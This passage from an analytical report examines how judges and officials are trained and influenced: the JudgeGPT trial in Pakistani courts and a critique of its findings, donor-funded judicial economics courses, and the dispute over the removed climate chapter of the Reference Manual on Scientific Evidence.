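Some European courts put scientists and engineers on the bench alongside lawyers. *Judging patents* reports that Switzerland relies mainly on part-time technical judges who also work as patent attorneys and earn a fee for each case. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers much of the European Union, also uses technical judges. They can question an expert witness as an equal, which few generalist judges can do. But a part-time judge may rule on a question and argue it for a client a month later. Panels also normally give one joint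 decision, so it is hard to tell what the technical judge contributed. A court could test their effect by adding technical judges to some panels at random and comparing how often higher courts overturned panels with and without them.

### Whether specialist courts favour patent holders

A court that hears one subject, mostly from the same lawyers, may come to share their views. Critics have long suspected the Federal Circuit of favouring patent holders. The district judge Patti Saris points out that the number of patents the United States granted grew by less than 1% a year from 1930 until 1982, when Congress created the court, and more than quadrupled over the next thirty years (nearly 5% a year). The court can't explain all of this growth, because the same decades brought personal computers and biotechnology, and Saris also blames a patent office that treated applicants as customers.

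Court decisions are better evidence than patent grants. The economists Matthew Henry and John Turner found that the new court was less willing than its predecessors to uphold a finding that a patent was invalid. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* lists their study among those whose results could depend on which decisions were counted. Even if the new court did favour patent holders more, the old appeals courts may have been too hostile to patents, and the change may have corrected that.

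Experience, by contrast, seems to make trial judges less favourable to patent holders, who appear to do better in district court before judges who have seen few patent cases. Specialisation therefore doesn't have one fixed political effect. Trial judges may grow tired of weak patent suits after seeing many, while an appeals court may come to value patents because its standing depends on them. This also complicates the reversal studies. If experienced trial judges find infringement less often, a lower reversal rate for their infringement rulings could mean that the Federal Circuit is more comfortable with one side winning.

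The law professor Arti Rai, whose work Kesan and Ball discuss, argues that specialist judges help most in trial courts, where the difficulty is understanding the facts. Tunnel vision is more dangerous on appeal, where judges set precedent. The United States does the opposite with patent cases, which generalist judges try and a specialised court, the Federal Circuit, hears on appeal. The generalist Supreme Court acts as a check on the Federal Circuit. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), it rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid test for obviousness, which had made weak patents hard to defeat.

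## Teaching judges and officials to use AI

A judge may need years of patent cases to become experienced, and most judges never hear that many. An AI assistant can help at once, and judges can learn to use one in weeks. Pakistan's judiciary had a strong reason to try one, because its trial courts had 1.86 million cases pending in 2024 and the country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT for these courts with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, and tested both the assistant and a course on using it.

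### The assistant and the two courses

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and has a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the system searches the library, picks the ten passages that match best, and gives them to the model along with the question. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages so the judge can check them. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases from the library, which makes invented citations less likely, but the model can still misread a real case.

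Both courses consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. In the tool course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. Its lectures recommended editing and summarising as useful, low-risk tasks. They warned against asking general legal questions that weren't tied to a particular statute or precedent, because chatbots are especially likely to make up the answers. The general course, which served as placebo training, covered legal databases, machine learning and AI bias.

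The researchers built the tool they tested, and one of them, Elliott Ash, lectured on both courses. They declare no competing financial interests. Talley similarly evaluated his own finance lessons.

| What the judges received | Judges | Start of training |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and the tool course | 1,197 | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492) and February 2025 (218) |
| JudgeGPT and the general course | 180 | February 2025 |
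| The general course only | 182 | February 2025 |

The groups are uneven because demand was high and the academy wanted most judges to get the tool and its course. A more serious problem is that many judges seem to have joined too late to have any chance of being in the first wave. Mehmood and colleagues counted 1,185 judges when they updated the trial's public registration in May 2024, so at least 374 of the eventual 1,559 seem to have joined after the first wave had finished its course. The first two waves contain 979 judges, almost exactly the 980 who had originally registered, which suggests that the last wave, which includes everyone who took the general course, consists of people who signed up later.

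The waves looked alike in age, experience and caseload, but later recruits may have differed in enthusiasm for AI. According to the registration, 205 of them applied after hearing about JudgeGPT. The safest comparison is among the 580 judges in the last wave, who all trained at the same time.

### What changed among the judges

The table shows how the two groups with JudgeGPT differed from the judges who took only the general course. It combines all three waves, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

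| Outcome | General course only | With JudgeGPT and the tool course | With JudgeGPT and the general course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins to JudgeGPT | 0 | +56* | +10* |
| Prompts sent to JudgeGPT | 0 | +212* | +25* |
| Use some generative AI at least weekly | 55% | +13 points* | +6 points |
| Support for judges using AI, from 1 to 4 | 3.5 | +0.23* | +0.23* |
| Belief that an AI course can raise productivity, from 1 to 4 | 3.6 | +0.15* | +0.07 |

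The login and prompt totals probably exaggerate the effect of the tool course, because judges in the first wave had the assistant for almost a year longer than those in the last. A fairer comparison counts from the week each judge got access. After 40 weeks of access, judges who had taken the tool course had each sent more than 200 prompts, while those with only the general course had sent fewer than 50. Mehmood and colleagues describe the effect as a fourfold increase in use.

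Some of that gap may still be due to when the judges started. Active users averaged 24 conversations a month with JudgeGPT in March 2024 and 13 a year later. The results for the last wave alone are also much weaker. Judges who took the tool course were 8 percentage points more likely to use some form of AI weekly than judges without JudgeGPT, and judges with JudgeGPT and the general course were 7 points more likely. Neither difference is statistically significant. But the question covered all AI products, so it could miss an increase in the use of JudgeGPT itself, and Mehmood and colleagues don't report logins separately for each wave.

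Support for AI rose by the same amount whichever course the judges took alongside JudgeGPT. The increase therefore seems to come from having the assistant, or being chosen to receive it, rather than from the tool-specific lessons. About a third of the judges did not answer the follow-up survey, but the increase remains after the researchers' standard adjustments for missing answers.

The number of people logging in to JudgeGPT each month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of registered accounts. Judges may have lost interest or moved to other products. Models far stronger than the GPT-4 family are now available, so the course's advice about which tasks to avoid may be out of date.

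### What judges asked the assistant

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts of 805 judges into categories. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations included a general legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. About 17% involved editing the judge's own text, 15% writing new text, 12% finding sources and 4% summarising a document.

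The tool course increased the shares of editing and summarising and reduced the share of general legal questions, so judges seem to have followed the lecturers' advice. But they probably still asked more general legal questions in total, and these are the risky ones. Most of the 805 judges had taken the tool course, so the share of such questions among those who took it must be near the overall 40%, which suggests about 80 for a judge who sent 200 prompts. Judges who had JudgeGPT but took only the general course sent fewer than 50 prompts of any kind over the same period. This calculation is rough because heavy users may have asked different things, but a course that makes each question safer can still increase the number of errors if people use the tool much more.

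In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do the central work of judging, such as choosing an outcome or writing the reasoning with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked what should be "the fate of case". Another asked whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling. The average judge asked how to decide a particular case in about 8% of their conversations.

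The researchers did not compare the assistant's answers with the judges' later rulings, which would have been the most direct test of whether JudgeGPT changed those rulings. When they registered the trial, they also hoped to examine conviction rates and how often plaintiffs won, but the 2026 paper reports neither.

### Cases closed and appeals

Because Pakistan's court records count closed cases by district, Mehmood and colleagues calculated each district's exposure, the number of its judges in the first wave divided by all judges working there in 2023. They then used a difference-in-differences to test whether closures in 2024 rose more in districts with higher exposure:

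cases closed = (district's usual level) + (national change that year) + β × (exposure, in 2024 only) + controls + error

Their estimate of β is 9,239, the number of extra cases a district would close each year if all its judges had taken the tool course. Median exposure was 20%, which implies 9,239 × 0.2 ≈ 1,848 extra cases a year for a district at the median, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

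This result is much weaker than the findings about individual judges, partly because the lottery caused only some of the differences in exposure. Suppose two districts have ten judges each, and eight sign up in one and two in the other. If half of those who sign up in each district get into the first wave, exposure is 40% in the first district and 10% in the second. That gap comes entirely from how many judges signed up, and courts with many judges who are enthusiastic about the course may have been speeding up anyway. Exposure was not clearly related to caseload or staffing before the trial, which is some reassurance, but a better analysis would also control for the share of judges who signed up.

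The exposure figures also seem to contain an error. A share can't exceed 1, but the summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The median of 0.20 is plausible, so the mistake may affect only some districts, perhaps ones where the figure is the number of trained judges instead of their share. If those values went into the regression, a few districts would largely determine the result.

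The reported precision suggests that they did. About 10% of the variation in closures is unexplained, which corresponds to typical errors of about 17,000 cases per district and year. With 118 districts and a true share that varies by about 0.2, the margin of error on β should be roughly 18,000 cases. The reported margin is about 1,200. This calculation assumes that errors are about the same size everywhere, which is unlikely, but the gap is very large.

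The implied effect per judge is also hard to believe, because judges would have had to close more extra cases than they had conversations with JudgeGPT. The researchers calculate that each trained judge closed 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. Active users had only 10 to 24 conversations a month with the assistant between March and August 2024, and many were general legal questions. The researchers also estimate that the courts saved $38.50 for each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT, but that figure depends on the same gain per judge and leaves out the labour costs of building and maintaining the assistant.

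Other things clearly changed in 2024, when closures in the district courts rose from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million, after falling from 3.7 million in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2022. Even if each of the 487 judges in the first wave had closed 462 extra cases in 2024, they would account for only about a seventh of that year's rise. Swings that large may partly reflect changes in how courts record cases. The estimate stays positive when the researchers use the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, but with full controls it is significant only at the 10% level. Court records for 2025 would help, though judges in the later waves also had the tool by then.

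Appeals fell slightly, by about 0.2 per 1,000 closed cases at median exposure, from an average of 19. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. It covers appeals to other judges in the same district courts, since decisions by higher courts can take years. The rate could also fall even if rulings did not improve. A case closed in December adds to that year's closures immediately, but the appeal may not arrive until the next year, so a rush of closures temporarily lowers the rate.

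### The written judgments

Most Pakistani trial judgments are not available in digital form, so the researchers collected about 4,000 through the courses. When they registered the trial, they had expected the academy to supply a random sample instead. Judges who submitted their own judgments may have picked their best. The main analysis of quality covers only 259 judges.

Detection software classified 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated, so some judges without JudgeGPT were probably using other tools. The share was about 8 percentage points higher among JudgeGPT users who had taken the tool course and 28 points higher among those who had taken the general course. The difference between the two courses isn't statistically significant, and the 28-point estimate has a margin of error of about 32 points, so this is only weak evidence that the tool course taught judges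 to edit with AI rather than paste in its text.

The researchers measured quality by having GPT-5-mini compare each judge's earlier and later judgments without being told which came first. It rated the later ones better 59% of the time for JudgeGPT users who had taken the tool course and 42% of the time for the control group. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect was not significant in a more cautious test of the two JudgeGPT groups together.

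Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model about as often as with each other (71% and 73% of comparisons). But an AI grader may give higher scores to prose that AI has polished, and so may good lawyers, even though a clear, well-organised judgment can be wrong about who should win.

The researchers checked for bias by having a model score the wording of each judgment from 0 to 3, once for reasoning hostile to women and once for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed significantly. The average gender score in the control group was 0.26, and the estimated effect of JudgeGPT with the tool course was about 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.15. That rules out a large shift in language, but not a shift of half the control group's average. A judge could also start ruling against women more often without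 writing anything hostile about them.

### Teaching officials the benefits or the harms

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports a separate trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned elite civil servants to workshops on AI. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and affected how they allocated public money, including how much went to digitisation. The trial also randomly assigned some officials to what the researchers call AI fairness activism, which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding they allocated.

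The effects seem to have reached the public. On an online platform where citizens could rate civil servants' efforts, ratings rose for officials who had taken the AI training, particularly for land disputes. Fairness activism lowered the ratings.

Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) registered what appears to be the same trial as *Training Policymakers in AI*. They planned to divide 300 deputy ministers equally among a workshop on the benefits of AI for policy, a workshop on its harms, and no training. Unlike the econometrics trial run by the same researchers, this plan included no placebo training. Comparing the two workshops would still control for the effect of attention, because both groups would get the same amount, but the officials in each could probably guess what the organisers hoped they would do.

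The registered workshops took place in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so what officials learned about AI then may have little to do with the systems they encounter now. The workshops' opposite effects are still informative, because officials would have moved in the direction of the facts they were given even if each workshop had been entirely accurate. Something similar happens in the model of the prosecutor. The workshops are not an ideal test of ideological capture, because they covered different facts. The results also don't show which level of digital spending was right. Higher ratings from citizens are some evidence that the training helped, but citizens may simply have liked officials who used more technology.

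### Current courses and guidance

Recent guidance for judges is mostly about their own use of AI. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, calls for a "cautious but positive" approach. AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them, and the tools must be robustly tested. The statement is for the senior judges and officials who plan training and pilot projects. Individual judges have separate guidance, last updated in October 2025. In Pakistan, the Supreme Court said in 2024 that judges who use JudgeGPT must verify its references and keep humans in control. In 2025, a United Nations report on AI in courts recommended training judges in AI and cited the JudgeGPT trial as the kind of study that could show how AI affects their rulings.

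Courses for policymakers and regulators are more likely to cover how to govern AI. Qhala Trust's *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers* describes classes in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, each with 30 to 60 participants, on how AI works and what it means for government. In February 2026, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, started a two-day course in Cairo for senior officials and regulators, with participants from Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan (UNDP, 2026). Policy fellows at the London School of Economics (LSE) have run AI governance courses in the Philippines and Latin America with Britain's Foreign Office (LSE, 2026). Other training teaches officials to use AI products. Pakistan's IT ministry made Google's AI training compulsory for all its staff, CW Pakistan reported in May 2026.

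Qhala Trust judged its classes from observation, participants' feedback and teachers' reflections. This evidence can help improve the teaching, but it can't show whether a regulator later wrote a better rule. If organisers randomly chose 30 of 60 applicants to train now and trained the rest later, they could reliably detect only gains of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The officials who studied econometrics gained about that much on their research methods exam, but the effect on real decisions is likely to be smaller. To detect a smaller effect, several classes would have to use the same test and combine their results.

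### From using AI to ruling on it

Learning to use an AI assistant prepares judges for only some disputes about AI. Judges who took the tool course practised checking plausible answers that might be false. They should be quicker to suspect a lawyer's brief that cites a case nobody can find, or an expert who relied on a chatbot. The course would help much less with judging a claim that a recording is a deepfake, which depends on how often detection methods fail. It would help even less in a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user, where the judge may have to decide what the company could have foreseen and what safeguards were practical.

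Using AI could also change how judges see the companies that make it. The judges who received JudgeGPT became more supportive of AI in their own work, whichever course they took. A judge who finds an assistant useful every day may be more willing to blame a user for misusing one. But that judge has probably also seen it make mistakes, and may take a complaint about a faulty answer more seriously than someone who has never used it. The JudgeGPT results include no rulings on disputes about AI, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

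To test whether judges learned to evaluate AI or only came to trust it more, Mehmood and colleagues could give the 580 judges in the last wave mock cases in which one side relies on AI evidence and the right answer is known, as in the simulated pollution rules. If the tool course taught judges to evaluate AI, those who took it should be better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. If using JudgeGPT only made judges more trusting, both groups that received it would accept more of both kinds. Many judges in the control group have probably used other chatbots by now, so the test would be more informative with new recruits who haven't started the course.

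## Who pays for the teaching and who controls its content

The people who taught the JudgeGPT and finance courses had no obvious stake in the outcome of particular cases, but many courses for judges depend on donors who do. A donor can influence judges without paying for false statements, because even an honest course can shift rulings through its choice of topics. Capture is therefore most likely to happen through control of the curriculum, and money matters mainly because it can buy that control. Critics on the left have made this complaint about economics courses, as have critics on the right about ones on climate science.

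### Corporate money and the Manne program

Manne said he raised money from large companies with antitrust in mind. In 1980 the Washington Post reported that the Law and Economics Center had 105 corporate contributors, including AT&T, IBM, Exxon, Shell, Ford and Pfizer, according to The Intercept. The donors were often in court before the judges their money helped to teach. The government was then suing both AT&T and IBM in two of the largest antitrust cases it had ever brought. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they had not known who the sponsors were, and that the sponsorship would not affect their decisions.

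Manne replied to critics that the program was strictly nonpartisan, since liberals such as Samuelson lectured alongside Friedman. Butler also defended its balance in his 1999 history. But according to The Intercept, conservatives gave the main lessons on antitrust, crime, immigration, the environment and family law, while the liberals kept to general subjects. Priest, who taught on the program, thought this was deliberate. In his view, a liberal economist became dangerous only when explaining how to improve the world with other people's taxes, which "Henry Manne would never allow".

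The Center's annual reports described its courses as an "objective view of economics" that had "favorable implications for private property and free markets". Both descriptions could be true of a lecture on rent control, which most economists expect to reduce the supply of housing, but they are harder to reconcile for a whole syllabus. An equally sound course that covered pollution, monopoly and unequal bargaining power as fully as the costs of regulation would have had less favourable implications for free markets.

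The Intercept does not describe any donor choosing a topic or a lecturer. Donors did not need to, because they knew the views of the organiser they funded, Manne, and he chose the curriculum. He admitted judges in order of application, which stopped donors from picking who attended but did not affect what the judges were taught.

Naidu, who co-wrote the Manne study, told The Intercept that a law and economics course in 2018 would have given judges a different policy view from one in the 1970s. He said the subject had become "fossilized" in the courts. If so, this would be one of the signs of ideological capture, because judges would be holding on to claims that economists had revised. But the Manne study measures only short-run effects, so it can't confirm this. The program's funding and its organisers' aims are well documented, but the evidence that it changed votes against agencies is much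 weaker. The study found no clear effect on antitrust, the subject Manne had in mind when he approached the companies.

### Economics for foreign competition officials

George Mason University's law school, which houses the Law and Economics Center, also has a Global Antitrust Institute. The institute gives short economics courses to judges and competition officials from other countries. Joshua Wright, who worked with Baye on a study of appeals from rulings by economics-trained judges, was its executive director for years.

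The New York Times reported in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Qualcomm had helped pay for the institute and that it taught a hands-off approach to antitrust. The companies had good reason to care what foreign officials thought, since by then the European Commission had fined Google in three competition cases and China had fined Qualcomm nearly $1 billion.

The institute's supporters can fairly answer that it teaches a principle American courts have accepted for decades, that competition law should protect consumers and not competitors. But some economists criticize that view, and an official from a country with a few dominant firms may need to hear their objections. A company facing an investigation would also be glad to fund an accurate course on how investigations go wrong, such as by blocking a merger that would have lowered prices. It would have less reason to fund a course on harmful mergers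 that regulators allowed.

The evidence shows who paid for the courses and why they might have wanted to, but no published study appears to have measured whether the courses changed any agency's decisions. Researchers could start with a comparison like the one Azgad-Tromer and Talley made for the Colorado finance workshop, which would need the institute's attendance lists and each agency's record of mergers blocked or cleared. The estimates would be rough because agencies decide few contested mergers a year. Assigning places by lottery and then testing applicants on mock mergers with known effects on prices would give a clearer answer.

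### The Climate Judiciary Project

The Environmental Law Institute, a nonpartisan research group in Washington, runs the Climate Judiciary Project, which teaches judges about climate science. Richardson (2025) reported for the Daily Caller News Foundation that nearly 2,000 judges had used its curriculum. The project's spokesman told The Daily Signal that the project gives judges "the tools they need to understand climate science" and doesn't take part in litigation or advise judges how to rule.

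In August 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began investigating the project on suspicion that it was trying to predispose judges towards people and governments suing over harm from fossil fuels. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the committee's letter also said that the project's experts were not neutral and had ties to organisations, some of them funders, that campaign against fossil fuels. The institute replied that its programs were like any other training that judges choose to attend, a defence Manne could also have made.

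The House Judiciary Committee sharpened these charges in *A Climate of Bias* (2026), its announcement of a hearing set for 19 November 2026. It accused the project of targeting judges likely to hear climate cases, presenting disputed attribution science as settled, and lacking a conflict-of-interest policy to keep climate litigators out of its materials and programs. The two listed witnesses were a Texas policy researcher and West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey, who had led a campaign against a climate chapter in the judges' handbook.

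The charge about attribution science depends on what the lecturers presented as settled. Attribution science estimates how far human emissions changed the chance or severity of an event. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a heatwave of a certain strength has a 4% chance of occurring each year in today's climate, and that climate models put the chance at 1% without human emissions. The share of the risk due to emissions is

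1 − (0.01 / 0.04) = 0.75, or 75%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease among smokers is due to smoking. For weather events, the main inputs come from climate models, which are more reliable for heatwaves than for storms. A city suing an oil company over a heatwave also has to link the heatwave to its own losses and establish the company's share of the world's emissions. Scientists broadly agree that humans have warmed the climate, but the later steps are more open to dispute. A lecturer who called the last step as settled as the first would be taking the plaintiffs' side. The committee's announcement does not distinguish between these steps.

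The charge about conflicts of interest is the more serious one. The institute says the project doesn't coordinate with parties to lawsuits, but that doesn't establish whether its lecturers work for those parties. The critics' evidence on money is weaker. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Extreme climate activists are manipulating judges* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency provided about 13% of the institute's revenue in 2023 and 8.4% in 2024. Those percentages cover the whole institute, and the awards included money for studies and evaluations, so the figures don't show that the agency paid to teach judges.

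Local governments have filed only about two dozen climate suits against the fossil fuel industry, too few to show whether the teaching affects rulings. Giving judges mock expert reports with known flaws would be a better test, provided that half of the reports exaggerated the link to emissions and half understated it.

### The climate chapter

On 31 December 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. It included a new chapter of about 90 pages on climate science by Jessica Wentz, a lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, both connected with Columbia University. On 29 January 2026, McCuskey (2026) and 26 other Republican state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw the chapter. Wentz and Horton (2026) replied point by point four weeks later in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference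 Guide on Climate Science"*. The table sets out the main exchanges.

| What the chapter did | Attorneys general | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Said humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate | It treats a disputed position in lawsuits as fact | Major scientific assessments reached this finding, and they know of no current US case that disputes it |
| Suggested that judges consider whether the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) accepts an expert's methods | It makes one side's view the baseline for all later rulings | It is one factor among several, and the *Daubert* test already asks about general acceptance |
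| Left out a 2025 Energy Department report that played down the effects of warming | It ignores experts who disagree | Five known contrarians wrote the report, and nobody peer-reviewed it before publication |
| Listed three things to consider when an expert infers local effects from regional trends | It is a "decision tree" for the central dispute in climate suits | A judge "could" consider them, and they concern whether to admit testimony, not who is liable |

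The authors make the stronger case in the first and third exchanges. In 2018 a lawyer for Chevron, one of the companies being sued, told a court that there was "no debate about climate science". The authors also point out that in January 2026 a federal court found the administration had broken the law in setting up the group that wrote the Energy Department's report. A handbook that gave that report equal space would have misled judges about what most climate scientists think.

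The fourth objection is the hardest to dismiss, because the parties in these suits will argue about whether a local loss can be traced to climate change. A list of considerations from the judiciary's own handbook will carry weight even if it is described as optional. But the Manual is largely meant to give guidance on disputed kinds of evidence, and its other guides do similar things. Its epidemiology guide, for example, has long discussed how large a statistical risk must be before a judge can infer that a chemical probably caused a particular patient's illness, a question that often decides injury suits.

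The attorneys general also called the chapter an unsolicited expert opinion given outside the litigation. Unlike expert testimony, a handbook isn't subject to cross-examination. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge who wants the chapter restored, told Eos that she used the Manual to supplement what the lawyers told her and sometimes "to supplant" it. This makes the choice of authors and reviewers more important than it would be for a textbook.

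### The lawyer behind the scenes

The critics' best evidence concerns how the chapter came about. In September 2026, House investigators published emails from the drafting, which Pielke (2026), already a critic of the chapter, describes in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. In December 2022, an adviser to the National Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested that he base it on his 2020 article with Wentz and Horton. Burger directs Columbia's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies.

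Burger told the organisers about this work. In March 2023 the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the new edition decided that it would be "inadvisable" for him to be an author, and asked Wentz and Horton to go ahead without him. It warned them that attribution was likely to come up in court, and that bias towards one legal position might "inadvertently surface" in the discussion of it. Burger kept helping with the drafting and editing, in his words "behind the scenes".

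Pielke calls this ghost authorship, and calculates that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather came from the 2020 article, word for word or lightly reworded. The overlap doesn't show who wrote those passages, because Wentz and Horton also co-wrote the article, and a footnote in the chapter acknowledged it as a source. The emails are stronger evidence. The committee had identified a conflict of interest and acted on it, but its decision seems to have had little practical effect.

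The other alleged conflicts are weaker. The Montana Department of Justice (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, objected that Wentz had written part of the Climate Judiciary Project's curriculum and that Horton had taught at its first events. It also objected that at least three scientists cited in the chapter had given expert testimony for climate plaintiffs. Leading researchers in any field that reaches the courts tend to become expert witnesses, so a chapter that cited none of them would leave out much of the best work. Wentz told ProPublica that she had never been a witness or a lawyer in climate litigation. According to the Montana letter, however, she contributed arguments to an amicus brief (a submission by someone who isn't a party to the case) against an oil-drilling project in Alaska.

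Eos reports that Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the chapter's review in a letter to the Wall Street Journal. An oversight committee of judges and scientists reviewed the draft, and a different group of judges and scientists then assessed it anonymously. That is more outside scrutiny than the Manne program's lectures are known to have had. However, peer reviewers check whether a text is accurate, and they usually can't know who else has been editing it.

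### The removal

The attorneys general had asked the Center to reply by 6 February. On 2 February, some of them wrote to Congress to suggest an investigation of the Center and possible cuts to its funding. On 6 February the Center's director, Rosenberg (2026), a federal judge, wrote to McCuskey in a single sentence that the Center had omitted the chapter, which had been online for 37 days. Rosenberg gave no reason, so it isn't known whether the Center had found a fault in the chapter or wanted to avoid a fight. The chapter had taken about three years to produce, and the Center can hardly have reviewed it thoroughly in eight days.

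McCuskey called the removal a "win for domestic energy production" (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). The Republican Attorneys General Association congratulated its members on getting rid of "ridiculous WOKE climate science" (Clark, *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*, 2026). These statements are as direct as anything the Manne program's organisers said about free markets. They suggest that the campaigners cared about the outcome of the climate suits as well as the neutrality of the courts.

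The Center had not yet distributed any printed copies of the edition, and future copies will also leave the chapter out, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Federal Judicial Center Confirms Climate Chapter Removal, Responds to West Virginia-Led Coalition*. In June a coalition of 23 attorneys general protested the removal (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Joins Letter to Federal Judicial Center*, 2026). A month later Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who had signed the January letter, joined the board of the foundation that supports the Center. *Grassley elevates climate manual critic to judicial foundation board* (Clark, 2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley chose her.

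The National Academies kept the chapter on their website for six more months, until their funding came under threat. In May, House Republicans asked the administration to consider barring the Academies from all federal money. In July, President Trump, who called the guidance "biased" and "fraudulent", told officials to look at the Academies' contracts and grants. On 7 August, the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review and took the chapter offline until it was finished. The review is about how the chapter was produced, "not about the validity of climate science". The Academies did not say who would conduct it, and a spokesperson expected it to finish by the fall (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). They do not appear to have published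 a result by early December, so neither official version of the Manual now includes the chapter.

### A sponsor's choice and a political veto

The plaintiffs' side in the climate suits helped write the chapter, and the attorneys general on the other side helped get it removed. McCuskey's letter mentions that the chapter discussed lawsuits "some of which we brought", and West Virginia was then suing New York's attorney general in one of the cases it cites. Whatever the merits of their objections, the attorneys general had asked the judiciary to remove material that judges might use in the attorneys general's own cases.

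A sponsor can affect only the judges who use the material it adds. A federal judge could decline Manne's invitation, and a foundation with other views could pay for a rival course. A political veto, by contrast, removes material from the official source, so it affects every judge who relies on that source, including those who would never go to a privately funded seminar. Gertner said that most judges use the Center's version of the Manual and may never see a copy kept elsewhere.

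A sponsor also has to produce something that others can examine and criticise, such as a syllabus or a chapter, whereas this chapter was removed without anyone having to propose a better one. The attorneys general objected mainly to the passages on attribution, damages and case law, but the Center also dropped the explanation of the greenhouse effect. It could have dealt with the conflict of interest and kept the undisputed science by adding a statement of Burger's interests or asking new reviewers to check the disputed passages.

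Judges without the chapter can still learn the science from both sides' experts, whom the lawyers will question. They did so before December 2025, and still do in the many fields that have no guide. The removal may matter more as a signal. Wentz fears that people will cite it as evidence of serious debate about whether humans are causing climate change, and a judge who knows only that the Center withdrew the chapter might draw that conclusion. Other authors may also avoid subjects that could provoke officials, and nobody can count how many chapters go unwritten as a result.

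McCuskey raised the opposite danger. If the Center could settle scientific questions in climate cases, he asked, what would stop it doing the same for drug injuries, elections or guns? The concern is reasonable. The usual protections are conflict-of-interest rules, mixed panels of reviewers and prompt corrections, and the Academies have begun to check whether theirs worked. But people will find it hard to see a review as independent if it starts weeks after a president threatens the institution's funding, even if its conclusions are right.

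The threat also shows that public funders, like private donors, can control content. According to the Montana letter, the federal government is the Academies' largest funder, at more than $200 million. The administration, which has tried to stop the climate suits, played no part in writing the chapter but could make publishing it very expensive.

The content clearly changed, but nobody has shown that the chapter's publication or removal affected a decision. Few judges can have read it in the 37 days it was on the Center's website.

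### What the disclosure rules cover

Since 2007, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, has required disclosure for privately funded seminars. The rule applies when an outside organisation pays more than a set amount for a federal judge to attend. The organiser must first disclose the seminar's funders, topics and speakers. The judge must then report attending on the court's website, normally within 30 days. Bar associations and some other established providers are exempt. Judges must also list paid travel in their yearly financial disclosures.

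The disclosure rule would have helped the judges of 1980 who didn't know which companies were paying for their economics lessons. Disclosures also make research possible, as they did for Baye and Wright. But compliance has been patchy. NPR reported in 2024 that dozens of federal judges had not fully disclosed free trips to seminars, some of them at luxury resorts.

Most of the teaching described here falls partly or wholly outside the rule. The rule doesn't cover the foreign officials who attend the Global Antitrust Institute's courses, or state judges, who hear most of the suits against oil companies. It may not apply to online classes, because nobody pays for the judge's travel. It also doesn't apply to the *Reference Manual*, because the judiciary publishes that itself.

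Naming the donors has a limited effect, because a sponsor can sway even a judge who knows its motive, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Disclosure can keep a judge from trusting a course too much, but it doesn't fill in the topics the organisers left out. Organisers could publish the full reading list and the subjects they considered and dropped, or let someone the donors did not choose set part of the syllabus. In a course on merger economics, for instance, a critic of the donors could choose a third of the cases.

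Lecturers and authors should also tell the judges they teach, not just the organisers, about their work for parties in pending cases. Burger told the organisers, and they took him off the list of authors. Wentz and Horton later thanked him in the chapter for his "insights and helpful feedback". If the chapter had also mentioned his clients, each judge could have decided how far to trust the pages on attribution.

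## Training, hiring and advice in bodies that govern advanced AI

Judges who lost the climate chapter could still consult decades of public research, but officials who govern advanced AI have less to consult because the companies they oversee hold much of the evidence and the technology changes within months. A short course is one way to prepare them. Agencies and courts can also hire specialists, consult neutral advisers or use AI tools. Each option creates a different way for others to influence their decisions.

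### Decisions that need technical judgement

Some AI companies publish risk reports assessing the dangers of their own models. Someone in government has to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a report in August 2026, part of which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That matters because a company whose AI improves its next AI could advance faster than outsiders can check the results.

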